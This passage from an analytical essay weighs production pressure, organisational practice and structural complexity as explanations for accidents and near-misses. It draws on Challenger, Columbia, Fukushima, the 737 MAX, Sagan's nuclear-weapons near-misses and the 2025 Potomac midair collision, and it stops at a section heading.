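The place row is hard to test with data on habits alone, as research on hospitals shows. In *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*, Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021) surveyed children's hospital organisations about their safety practices and compared the answers with a measure of serious harm to patients. Harm was less likely where safety culture scored higher (odds ratio 0.63, 95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.95), but the overall score for high-reliability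 practice had no clear relationship with harm (0.91, 0.78 to 1.05). Only 25 of the 95 invited organisations entered the analysis, and testing several scores makes it more likely that one will look important by chance. Even a firm result would not rule out pressure as an explanation, because a hospital with money to spare may find it easier to build a good safety culture, so a better study would measure both practice and pressure.

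### What people knew

In the simplest version of the pressure explanation, someone senior hears a warning and goes ahead anyway. In the practice explanation, the warning doesn't reach senior people, or it reaches them in a form that alarms nobody. Vaughan describes NASA's launch reviews as starting with thick packages of engineering charts and day-long arguments. By the top level, the material took up two pages and ten minutes, and no longer included the contradictory data.

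The structural account predicts that there will be no usable warning before an accident. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, argues that the small faults behind a normal accident look just like the countless other small faults in a system that is working properly, so investigators can pick out the important ones only afterwards. He points out that the other theories of accidents all assume that some recognisable warning came first.

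Pressure may have played a part even if a warning never reached the top. CANA's *Challenger Disaster* (2025), a short summary for clinicians, lists fewer reports of near-misses among the effects of production pressure. A manager can also overrule a warning without being under pressure, after honestly judging the risk to be acceptable. To support the pressure account, an investigator would also need evidence that someone outside wanted the output and that this affected the decision.

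Vaughan makes one testable prediction, that if NASA had had a risk-taking culture, it would seldom have delayed launches. It delayed *Challenger* three times and the previous shuttle flight seven times. This is a fair argument against the idea that managers always put the schedule first, but a less persuasive one against pressure in general, because an agency that has already postponed a flight several times may feel more pressure to launch it.

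The amoral calculator from the previous section breaks rules knowingly, and may leave evidence of this in the paperwork. Vaughan cites documents in which Ford executives compared the cost of redesigning the Pinto car with the cost of deaths in accidents. Such evidence seems to be unusual, though. She also cites Grabosky's 1989 review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, in which only two contained evidence that anyone had carefully weighed costs and benefits. If the practice account is right, the files should mostly show people following procedure, because they did not think they were departing from it.

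A large number of waivers may show only that people followed the rules. Vaughan found that a NASA waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after an extra engineering review. Before the *Challenger* disaster, a NASA manager had repeatedly waived a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and members of the presidential commission took this to mean that he had ignored a rule. But the constraint required the extra review and did not forbid flight. An investigator could look for signs of pressure by checking whether the engineering analysis came before or after the decision, and whether waivers became more common as deadlines approached.

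In the culture of production that Vaughan describes, people respond to pressure without noticing it. Their paperwork would look exactly as the practice account predicts, even though Congress and the White House had created the pressure. Clean files can therefore refute the claim that managers knowingly gambled, but not the pressure account as a whole.

### Which faults combine

If an organisation does not learn, the same faults should recur in its near-misses. Pressure should also produce familiar faults, such as overdue maintenance and skipped inspections, especially where managers have cut time or money. The structural account predicts combinations of faults that nobody has seen before and that rarely recur.

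Downer uses probability to explain the lack of repetition, and says that Perrow is less explicit about it. Suppose a system has a billion possible coincidences, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of happening in a given year. On average, one will happen each year, but the same one is very unlikely to happen twice.

Whether a combination of faults counts as novel depends on how finely it is described. Three Mile Island is Perrow's main example of a normal accident, but Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, argues that management failures readily explain it. The trade journal NEI Magazine reports a precursor event at another plant, Davis-Besse, and that two of the reactor manufacturer's technical staff had identified how misleading the pressuriser's water-level reading could be. The misleading reading was therefore a known problem, though the exact sequence of faults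 at Three Mile Island may have been new. Researchers using this row should decide how finely to describe faults before sorting them.

Downer uses the term *epistemic accident* for an accident caused by a well-founded engineering belief that turns out to be false, rather than by complexity. He applies it to a 1988 flight in which an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost an 18-foot strip of its fuselage. Engineers had believed that cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, and that any tear would stop at the edge of a small panel. Instead, many tiny cracks along a line of rivets suddenly joined up. Downer expects such accidents mainly in highly innovative systems and, unlike normal accidents, expects them to recur. A fault that is both surprising and repeated therefore fits none of the columns in the table well. The American investigators blamed Aloha's maintenance programme, which is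 a practice explanation. The airline replied that it had complied with the regulator's requirements.

### Which rows separate the accounts

The best evidence for distinguishing the pressure account from the practice account is when near-misses occur and whether they become less common once pressure eases. If near-misses rise and fall with an outside demand, that is evidence for pressure, even if the pressure acted entirely through skipped checks and missing labels. The combination of faults is more useful for judging whether bad habits or complex technology caused the remaining near-misses. Downer says that few theorists deny that normal accidents happen and that the argument is largely about how common they are, so it is worth estimating the share of near-misses that involve novel combinations of faults.

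Warnings and paperwork are often consistent with both explanations, because political pressure nearly always acts through organisational practice. Where near-misses occur can help separate the explanations only if some well-run plants are under heavy pressure and some badly run ones are not. If the plants under the most pressure also have the worst practices, comparing plants cannot show which factor matters.

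Suppose investigators would find a missed check in 90 per cent of near-misses whichever explanation were true. Finding one would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change anyone's view of which explanation is right, however shocking the missed check is.

### A worked example

A hypothetical space agency has to meet launch dates announced by its government. The weeks just before these dates contain 25 per cent of the agency's exposure, measured in hours of work. The practice account predicts that they will also contain 25 per cent of its near-misses. The pressure account does not supply a figure, so the researcher has to stipulate one. This example uses 50 per cent, which would make near-misses three times as frequent per hour in the deadline weeks as in the rest of the year.

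The agency's log contains 40 near-misses, and 18 of them fall in the deadline weeks. The practice account would lead the researcher to expect 10, and the pressure account 20. Each near-miss inside those weeks is twice as probable under the pressure account (50 ÷ 25). Each one outside them is two-thirds as probable (50 ÷ 75). Multiplying the ratios for all 40 gives the likelihood ratio:

2¹⁸ × (2/3)²² ≈ 35

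The timing of these near-misses is about 35 times as probable under the pressure account as under the practice account. The odds that the pressure account is true also depend on how likely each account seemed beforehand. Someone who had thought the practice account ten times as likely should now think the pressure account about three and a half times as likely. The structural account predicts 25 per cent, as the practice account does, so the same evidence counts equally against it.

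The result depends heavily on the stipulated figure. If the pressure account had predicted 35 per cent, the ratio would have been about 18 to 1 in its favour. If it had predicted 75 per cent, the ratio would have been 81 to 1 against it, because 18 near-misses is far short of the 30 it would then have predicted. A researcher who chooses the figure, or which weeks count as deadline weeks, after seeing the log can make the pressure account look better or worse.

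The calculation also assumes that the near-misses are independent, but one bad batch of valves might cause several in the same week. If the 40 near-misses were 20 pairs, each with a single cause, there would be only 20 independent events, nine of them in the deadline weeks. The likelihood ratio would drop to about 6 to 1.

The calculation also assumes that near-misses are equally likely to be reported throughout the year. According to the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, Tjerk van der Schaaf of Eindhoven University of Technology has pointed out "blind spots" in reporting systems that leave many types of near-miss unreported. A blind spot that hid the same share of near-misses all year would not bias the calculation, which uses only the proportion in the deadline weeks, but a change in reporting as the deadline approaches would. Hurried staff may report less, which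 would hide some of the effect of pressure, while extra inspectors before a launch may notice more and create a false cluster. A researcher who can estimate the reporting probability in each period can correct for the difference.

Finally, apart from any effect of pressure, an hour of work has to be equally dangerous in both periods. Fuelling a rocket is more hazardous than filing drawings, and more of it happens just before a launch. If the agency measures exposure only in hours, the practice account should predict more than 25 per cent. Comparing the same kind of work near a deadline and at other times, such as fuelling, would deal with much of this problem.

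### When pressure harms only badly run units

Pressure might do no harm in a unit whose staff refuse to skip checks, but a great deal in one where they already skip them. Comparing well-run and badly run units could test this. Suppose auditors had rated the agency's units before the year began, and the two groups had equal exposure. The well-run units might then have had 12 of the 40 near-misses, with 3 (25 per cent) in the deadline weeks, and the badly run units 28, with 15 (54 per cent) in those weeks.

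In the badly run units, the likelihood ratio is about 170 to 1 in favour of the pressure account's figure of 50 per cent, while in the well-run units it is about 5 to 1 in favour of the practice account's figure of 25 per cent. Combining the two gives the same 35 to 1 as before, which does not show that pressure seems to matter in only half the agency. But the well-run units had only 12 near-misses, so the evidence that pressure does them no harm is fairly weak.

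Either remedy would reduce near-misses in this agency. The badly run units had 13 near-misses in the three-quarters of their exposure that fell outside the deadline weeks. At that rate they would have had about 4 in the deadline weeks instead of 15, so removing the pressure would prevent about 11 a year. Bringing these units up to the standard of the others would prevent 16. Doing both would still prevent only 16, because pressure adds no near-misses in a well-run unit.

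## Accident inquiries and historical reconstructions

Most of the evidence about practice and pressure comes from accident inquiries, whose investigators can compel testimony and obtain memos that organisations normally keep private. The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* is the best case for comparing the two explanations. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. A presidential commission, a congressional committee and a sociologist then studied largely the same documents and disagreed about why NASA had launched it.

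### The seals before *Challenger*

The accounts of the *Challenger* accident agreed about the physical cause. Each of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters was a stack of steel cylinders. Two rubber O-rings at each joint kept the burning gas inside, with the second ring as a backup, and a layer of putty protected the rings from the heat. On *Challenger*, a joint in the right-hand booster leaked.

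The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces the fault in the booster joints to the 1970s. NASA chose Morton Thiokol to build the boosters in 1973 mainly because its bid was the cheapest, and thought the technical weaknesses in its proposal would be easy to correct. In 1977 engineers filled a steel case with water under high pressure, and the joint opened slightly when it should have tightened. Thiokol did not expect this to cause serious problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He drafted two more memos for his superior to sign, one of which warned of hot gas leaks and catastrophic failure, but the investigators found no reply to either.

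Hot gas first damaged an O-ring seal in flight in November 1981, on the second shuttle mission, when it burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring. Nobody mentioned this at the top-level review before the next mission. A year later Marshall accepted that the secondary ring might not work once the joint had opened. NASA's rules required a backup, so the joint needed a waiver, which NASA headquarters granted in March 1983.

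It is hard to tell from the paperwork why NASA granted the waiver. Thiokol had written the technical case for keeping the joint almost four months before NASA granted it, which suggests that engineering judgement came first. But headquarters signed the waiver only days before the next launch. According to the Rogers Commission, two shuttle managers said in interviews that the purpose was to let that mission fly, while the official who signed it denied any connection.

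O-ring damage became common in 1984. Thiokol calculated that hot gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring. A ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in the laboratory, so managers accepted the risk with a margin of 0.005 inches. In January 1985, on the coldest launch so far, soot got past the primary rings in two joints between cylinders, and heat reached a secondary ring. That July, after another flight had come back with an eroded secondary ring, Marshall imposed a launch constraint. Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, then waived the constraint for six flights in a row.

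Seal damage in the space shuttle's booster rockets increased in 1984, when NASA was trying to fly more often. Production pressure may not fully explain the increase, because NASA had also changed how it tested the seals. Workers checked them before a flight by pumping air between the rings, and they had recently raised the air pressure from 50 or 100 pounds per square inch to 200. Engineers at both Marshall and Thiokol suspected that the higher pressure was making holes in the putty, which then directed jets of hot gas at the rings. One of the first nine flights had damage at a joint between cylinders, compared with over half of flights after the higher pressure became standard.

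Each damaged seal was a near-miss, but some of NASA's records omitted the damage. After the accident, Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, reviewed the anomaly reports that Marshall's booster project had sent him. The reports did not include the seal erosion because the project had not classed it as an anomaly, although Marshall was tracking some of the damage in its own system.

### The night before the launch

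On 27 January forecasters predicted an overnight low of about 22°F at the launch site in Florida. Thiokol's engineers feared that the cold would stiffen the rings and make them slower to seal the joints. After a first telephone call early that evening, one Marshall manager thought Thiokol wanted a delay, while his boss thought the company was only raising questions.

A second call began at 8.45 pm, with 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. In testimony that the Rogers Commission printed, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly said he had argued against launching. He compared sealing a joint with a cold ring to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. Someone asked him to quantify his concern, and he could not. Someone else pointed out that soot had also got past a seal at 75°F. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, nevertheless recommended against launching with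 the seals below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any previous flight.

NASA's managers reacted sharply. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights. He later agreed that he might have said something about having to wait until April.

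Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice-president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund changed his mind. Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Four senior officials, including Aldrich and the launch director, testified that they never heard about Thiokol's objections before the launch.

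Lund's explanation is probably the most useful testimony about pressure. He said Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that night it was trying to prove that the motor would fail, and it couldn't. Boisjoly described the same reversal. He also felt that his managers were under a lot of pressure, but when a commissioner asked where it came from, he cited only the comments of NASA staff on the call. Mason said those comments had made little difference to him. The testimony is good evidence that NASA pressured its contractor, but it does not show that anyone outside NASA demanded a launch that day.

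### The Commission and the House committee

The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials who approved Challenger's launch would have done so if they had known all the facts. It criticised a management structure that let safety problems bypass senior officials, and Marshall's tendency to handle serious problems internally. Its investigators were also surprised that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the pre-launch teleconference. These findings support organisational practice as an explanation. But the Commission also concluded that Thiokol had reversed its advice "to accommodate a major customer", which is commercial pressure.

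In a separate chapter on the schedule, the Rogers Commission reported that NASA wanted to fly 24 missions a year by 1990 but was already struggling with nine in 1985. Many contract employees at the Florida launch site worked 72 hours a week or more. On 6 January 1986, three weeks before the accident, a liquid oxygen problem occurred less than five minutes before a planned launch, and investigators cited fatigue and shift work as major factors. This near-miss is much more clearly connected to the schedule than the damaged seals are. Politicians also added directly to the strain. A senator and a congressman were added late to two crews, and each late change disrupted the planning of other flights. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* reprints the Commission's conclusion that the country's reliance on the shuttle had put "relentless pressure" on the agency to fly more.

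The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) drew on the Rogers Commission's database and ten hearings of the committee's own. The committee found that information about the seals had reached every level of shuttle management, and that top NASA and Thiokol staff had made poor technical decisions about it for years. It therefore rejected the view that poor communication was the underlying problem. It also said more bluntly than the Commission that the drive for 24 flights a year had directly contributed to unsafe launches, and that the committee itself, Congress and the administration had all helped to create that pressure.

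The two bodies were partly discussing different information. Senior officials had heard about the damaged seals over the years, but not about the argument on 27 January. They could have learned of that argument through better reporting, but if the House committee was right, they already knew about the seals and had let flights continue.

### Vaughan's reconstruction

Vaughan began her research expecting to find misconduct. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that the Commission's report made NASA's managers look amoral and reckless. She changed her mind in the National Archives, where she read an exchange between a commissioner and a NASA manager and concluded that the commissioner had not understood the terms NASA used.

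Vaughan worked mainly from the Commission's files, which held more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents, including over 9,000 pages of depositions, the agency's written rules, engineering reports and printouts from its problem-tracking system. She also used interviews and earlier investigations. Her evidence for the normalization of deviance is a chronology of decisions about the boosters from 1977 onwards, which let her judge each decision by what the engineers knew when they made it.

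Vaughan describes less dramatic pressure in the teleconference. Expensive launch preparations were due to begin at midnight, so Thiokol's staff set themselves a deadline, rushed, and sent their charts without checking them together. NASA's managers found errors that contradicted Thiokol's own argument. Vaughan says these managers always challenged engineers hard, but were harsher that night because a flawed analysis was threatening the schedule. While Thiokol's staff talked privately, people at the other two sites expected them to stop the launch, but Thiokol's engineers did not know this. When the call resumed, NASA could not tell that those engineers still objected. All but one of the engineers expected further damage to the seals but no disaster, and the one who feared a disaster had not felt entitled to speak.

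Vaughan writes that production pressure "played a critical role in the fatal decision", and that worries about cost and delay had kept the engineers from halting flights long enough to run more tests. She also says that NASA's leaders, Congress and the administration "set up the tragedy" with political bargains that made routine, cheap spaceflight a priority. She rejects the claim that anyone knowingly broke rules or gambled with the crew's lives, but someone who believes that *Challenger* would not have launched without the political pressure of the preceding decade could still cite her in support.

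Her claim that nobody broke a rule is easier to dispute. The House Committee on Science and Technology found that Marshall's shuttle projects manager may have violated a policy directive by failing to report the teleconference to headquarters. Aldrich testified that programme requirements called for critical problems to be reported to him. Mulloy answered that his level had resolved the issue, with no launch criterion violated and no waiver needed. The disagreement is about whether a problem is still critical once the contractor has withdrawn its objection, which the written rules may not settle.

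The archive is also better evidence of what engineers calculated than of what managers privately thought. People rarely write down that they are taking a gamble, and witnesses in depositions had good reason to say they had followed procedure. Memos written before the accident weren't shaped by that motive, and they show engineers doing real analysis, which makes a conspiracy unlikely. But they don't rule out the possibility that a manager accepted a weak argument more readily because it allowed the launch to go ahead.

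### Did politics displace professional judgement?

Romzek and Dubnick (1987), in *Accountability in the Public Sector*, give politics a much more central role. Vaughan used the internal files behind the Commission's report, whereas they started from the Commission's investigation, which they considered too narrow, and examined the demands that the American political system makes on NASA. They distinguish four ways in which a public agency answers for its conduct: legal, political, bureaucratic and professional. NASA's strength in the 1960s was professional accountability, which relies on the standards of an agency's experts. They argue that NASA became distracted from those standards as it tried to satisfy politicians and its own hierarchy.

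Vaughan cites their article and adopts much of it. She says that by the 1980s the booster engineers were trying to satisfy technical standards, political demands about cost and schedule, and a growing number of procedures all at once. But she thinks the technical standards had survived and contributed to the accident. NASA's technical culture required numbers, and Boisjoly had only observations about the colour and spread of soot. His colleagues said afterwards that they hadn't had the data to convince NASA.

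The testimony supports both views. Lund's change of hats is close to what Romzek and Dubnick describe, since a manager's priorities replaced an engineer's recommendation. The demand for numbers fits Vaughan better. Romzek and Dubnick warned that NASA's reforms after the accident were moving it even further from professional accountability and could make its problems worse. They also called the political demands on NASA legitimate. This is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to protect an agency from politics altogether, because in a democracy somebody has to decide how much to spend on a space programme.

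### *Columbia*, Fukushima and the 737 MAX

Seventeen years after *Challenger*, a piece of insulating foam damaged *Columbia*'s wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam. Foam had fallen off on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance matter. Engineers who wanted pictures of the wing in orbit had to prove there was a danger, much as Lund had. The board also described outside pressure. The shuttle programme had lost about 40 per cent of its purchasing power in a decade, and managers were trying to meet a February 2004 deadline for the space station. The resemblance to *Challenger* suggests that bad practice can outlast a change of staff, but tight budgets and ambitious schedules had also persisted.

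Japan's parliament set up its own commission after an earthquake and tsunami caused three reactors to melt down at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. The commission's report (2012) called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, TEPCO. Its most specific evidence was that TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's site could cut off all its electricity, yet TEPCO did not take adequate precautions and the regulator did not force it to. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. This is much stronger evidence of regulatory capture than anything in the *Challenger* files, though the commission also found failures of practice, including poor training for severe accidents.

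Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) blamed, among other things, Boeing's rush to compete with a new Airbus model. It also criticised the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) delegation of certification work to Boeing's own employees. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents who did this work said they had perceived undue pressure. The committee also found that Boeing had withheld important information from the FAA, including a test in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to the software's behaviour. The "amoral calculator" explanation therefore fits the 737 MAX better than it fits *Challenger*. Yet both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the aircraft had met the certification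 rules, so an inquiry that looked only for broken rules could have missed much of what went wrong.

### What an inquiry can and cannot show

Inquiries are good at establishing who knew what and when. Ray's objection dates from 1977, so it was not hindsight. Inquiries also obtain testimony that would be hard to get any other way, such as who heard of Thiokol's objections. Recollections of tone or motive are less reliable. Mulloy could not say exactly when he had made his remark about April, even though the disaster gave him reason to remember that evening.

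An inquiry into one accident cannot show how often the same conditions do no harm. The people on the teleconference similarly left out the flights without damage. They compared two flights on which soot had passed the seals, one cold and one warm, and some concluded that temperature did not matter. The Rogers Commission later plotted the damaged flights alone and then all the flights together. Of the 24 flights before *Challenger*, seven had damage or signs of heating at the joints between cylinders. The joint temperatures on those seven ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. But all four flights below 65°F were among the seven, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones, and *Challenger*'s joints were colder still, at about 31°F. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the damaged ones would have been less than 1 in 250.

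Finding waivers, tight budgets and overruled engineers before an accident does not show that they caused it, because the same conditions may also be present when no accident follows. Before the Challenger accident, NASA's Lawrence Mulloy had waived the same launch constraint for six missions that landed safely, and NASA was under schedule pressure then too. Researchers can compare Fukushima with the Onagawa nuclear plant, which a different company ran under the same regulator. Onagawa met a tsunami of similar height and shut down safely, largely because it stood on higher ground. A weak regulator therefore cannot be the whole explanation, since the companies' own choices also mattered.

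Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, the Commission's view was that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Whether they should have known depends on how many other problems looked equally serious at the time. Vaughan writes that the shuttle had 60 million parts, and the House Committee on Science and Technology complained that NASA circulated so much information that its staff could not pick out what was important. Hindsight especially biases readers against the structural account, which predicts that nobody could have recognised the warnings.

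The causes an inquiry finds depend partly on who conducts it and what they have been asked to do. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reported in February 1986 that Rogers had already called the launch procedure "clearly flawed" after three days of testimony. The full report, published in June, named the decision process as the contributing cause and dealt with the schedule in a later chapter. The House committee had authorised the shuttle's funding, so it had a motive to put most of the blame on NASA's technical managers. Its admission that Congress had contributed to the pressure therefore deserves more weight. Vaughan's conclusion that the managers had not been reckless also deserves more weight, because she had expected the opposite.

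Later inquiries are not always independent of earlier ones. Columbia Magazine reports that Vaughan was asked to sit on the *Columbia* board, whose findings echoed those about *Challenger*. The astronaut Sally Ride served on both the Rogers Commission and the *Columbia* board. Their experience probably helped the board recognise a pattern that newcomers would have missed, but the second shuttle inquiry confirms the first less strongly than one by investigators who had never studied *Challenger* would have.

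## Archives of near-misses

An inquiry works back from a disaster to its causes, so it seldom covers the occasions when similar mistakes did no harm. Archives of near-misses record many such occasions. The best-known study of such an archive is Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which used formerly classified records of the American nuclear arsenal to test normal accident theory against high-reliability theory.

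### Why Sagan chose nuclear weapons

Sagan chose a case that ought to have favoured high-reliability theory. The armed forces had strict discipline and plenty of money for backups and training. Their leaders badly wanted to avoid an accidental nuclear war, and there had never been an accidental nuclear detonation. If an organisation with these advantages still had dangerous near-misses, Perrow's pessimism would be more credible for organisations with fewer advantages.

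The arsenal was a less favourable case in one respect, because governments wanted weapons they could launch within minutes. This demand for readiness conflicted with safety much as demand for output does in a power plant.

Sagan examined the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, the early-warning system and the 1968 crash of a bomber near Thule, Greenland. According to Robertson's review of *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan then used later events, such as the October 1973 nuclear alert, to check whether the military had learned from its earlier mistakes.

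### A bear, a test tape and a burning bomber

On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which triggered alarms at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring mistake set off the wrong alarm, which ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots knew that there would be no drills during the crisis, so they believed that war had begun. They were about to take off when an officer drove towards them with his lights flashing and stopped them.

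Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey warned the air defence command that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. They had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and in the confusion they mistook the simulation for a real missile. The command became sure that the warning was false only when nothing exploded at Tampa.

The Thule crash shows how a backup can create a new danger. The United States kept a B-52 bomber circling near its radar station at Thule, which watched for Soviet missiles. If contact with the station failed, the bomber's crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. In January 1968 a fire broke out on the bomber after someone had put foam cushions near a heating vent. The crew bailed out, and the aircraft crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board.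 The bombs' conventional explosives blew up and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. If the bomber had hit the station, commanders would have lost contact with both at once, as they expected to in a Soviet attack.

*Limits of safety* (1995), a conference abstract, summarises Sagan's three conclusions. The first is that extra safety devices in a complex organisation often create hidden ways for several safeguards to fail together, as at Thule. The second is Perrow's point about tight coupling. The third is that members' "parochial interests" limit what the organisation learns from accidents and near-accidents. Officers had careers and units to protect, and some bomber crashes disappeared from the official histories.

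The first two conclusions support the structural account, but the third and the later incidents support the practice account. During the 1973 alert, mechanics repairing an alarm at a Michigan base accidentally set it off, and bomber crews ran to their aircraft. In 1979, test data again produced a false warning of attack, this time at the air defence command's headquarters. A bear combined with a wiring mistake is the sort of coincidence that Perrow's theory predicts. But false alarms and test tapes were known hazards after 1962, and an organisation that learned well from its near-misses would have guarded against them.

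The archive is less useful for testing the effect of pressure. Near-misses seem to cluster in the Cuban crisis, as the pressure account predicts, but exposure also rose about fivefold as the Air Force went from keeping about a dozen armed bombers in the air to more than sixty. Historians have also searched the records of those two weeks more thoroughly than those of quieter years. One episode does show people failing to adapt to the crisis. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) retells Sagan's story of an Atlas missile at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California that was ready for a test when the alert began. Crews fitted nuclear warheads to the missiles around it, then launched the unarmed missile on its test flight as planned. Soviet observers could have mistaken the launch for the start of an attack.

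### Luck or strong defences?

Sagan's near-misses do not settle the question, raised by Leveson and colleagues, of whether luck or strong defences prevented accidents. Experts also disagree on how many near-misses there were. In an email discussion among safety researchers in 2013, Leveson referred to one near-miss in more than sixty years and called this "an astounding achievement". Another participant replied that there had been several, and a newspaper had just reported some 700 incidents. Andrew Rae of the University of York expected the 700 to include stubbed toes and badly completed forms. In his contribution to the discussion, *USAF Nuclear Accidents prior to 1967*, Downer (2013) said that serious cases were numerous and that secrecy had kept many out of books until recently.

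The absence of an accidental detonation is weak evidence that nuclear weapons have been handled safely, just as 24 safe flights were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. Even if each of 30 serious near-misses had a 1 in 50 chance of ending in a nuclear explosion, the chance of no explosion would be about 55 per cent.

Near-miss archives would be much more useful if they recorded which defences remained in each case and how often each of them fails. In 1961 a B-52 broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government weapons engineer who reviewed the accident eight years later concluded that one simple low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. Even with only that switch left, the bomb was quite safe if such switches fail once in a million uses, but the country was lucky if they fail once in fifty.

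Researchers would also have to find out whether the last defence was planned. If the officer at Volk Field was following a rehearsed procedure for stopping aircraft, the procedure would probably work again, but if he improvised, someone at another base might not think to do the same.

### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The jet was about to land on runway 33, which took about 7 per cent of arrivals when aircraft were landing towards the north. The helicopter was on Route 4, which follows the river's east bank. According to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, a helicopter flying over that bank at the route's maximum height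 would pass about 75 feet below a jet on a normal approach to runway 33.

 In fact the helicopter was too high: the two aircraft met at about 278 feet, and the route's limit was 200.

Several organisations already had records of encounters between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport. They included the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, and ASIAS, a programme through which the FAA and airlines pool safety data.

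| Record | Who could see it | Period | Encounters with helicopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports | Airlines, ASIAS | Feb 2020 – Oct 2024 | 85 close calls |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | FAA, ASIAS | Mar 2013 – Mar 2024 | 90 close calls |
| NASA's database of voluntary reports | Anyone | 1988 – 2024 | 33 close calls |
| Army near-miss reports | Army | Oct 2019 – Feb 2025 | None near the airport |
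| Airliners' collision-warning systems | Airlines, ASIAS | 2021 – 2024 | 5,328 traffic alerts and 78 commands to climb or descend |
| Radar tracks, Routes 1 and 4 | FAA | Jan 2018 – Feb 2025 | 348 within 500 feet |
| Radar tracks, commercial flights | FAA, ASIAS | Oct 2021 – Dec 2024 | 15,214 within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically |

These figures should not be added together, because one event may appear in several records and the figures measure different things. Daleo, in the aviation magazine *FLYING*, called the roughly 15,000 radar encounters "near misses", but the NTSB cautions that radar tracks do not show whether the pilots could see each other and were deliberately keeping apart. In 85 of those encounters, the aircraft came within 1,500 feet laterally and 200 feet vertically, which left much less room for error.

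The warning system does not issue commands to climb or descend when a descending aircraft is below 900 feet. Aircraft landing on runway 33 crossed Route 4 well below that height, so the count of commands missed conflicts there. Airliners at the airport received 13.9 commands per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally, which made the airport look safer than average.

### Who knew, and why the route stayed

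The FAA had the best data on near-misses but made little use of it to study them. It used one set of radar tracks mainly to study efficiency. A second system automatically flagged 874 risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classified none of the encounters as a near midair collision. The jet's operator, PSA Airlines, could not see the FAA's radar-based measures of how close aircraft came.

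The Army knew even less. In the thirteen months before the collision, about half of the helicopter flights on the northern part of Route 4 exceeded the height limit at some point, but the Army did not collect the flight data that would have shown this. Its pilots in the brigade concerned had filed no hazard reports in the previous year. Helicopter crews often never found out that they had set off an airliner's warning system. One operator changed its procedures after learning that its helicopters had done so.

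The controllers in the airport's tower understood the danger best. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a working group of controllers proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. The group later suggested marking collision "hotspots" on helicopter charts. The FAA rejected the markings because its chart rules used the term for hazards on the ground. Members of the group recalled getting little explanation of why the route stayed where it was. The FAA could not produce any record of the annual route reviews its own rules required.

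These findings are strong evidence for the practice account because a warning from people with direct experience reached an organisation that could have acted on it. *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the NTSB's summary of its findings, likewise criticises the FAA for not acting on recommendations from local controllers and helicopter operators.

Events in the tower that night also fit. One controller was handling both aeroplanes and helicopters, 12 aircraft in all about 90 seconds before the collision. He had felt "a little overwhelmed" earlier, when he had ten. Homendy (2026), the NTSB's chair, told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the tower had enough staff to split the job between two people, and that the supervisor could have done so. In 2023 the tower had stopped requiring supervisors to write down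 their reasons for combining the two positions.

### Did Congress make the collision more likely?

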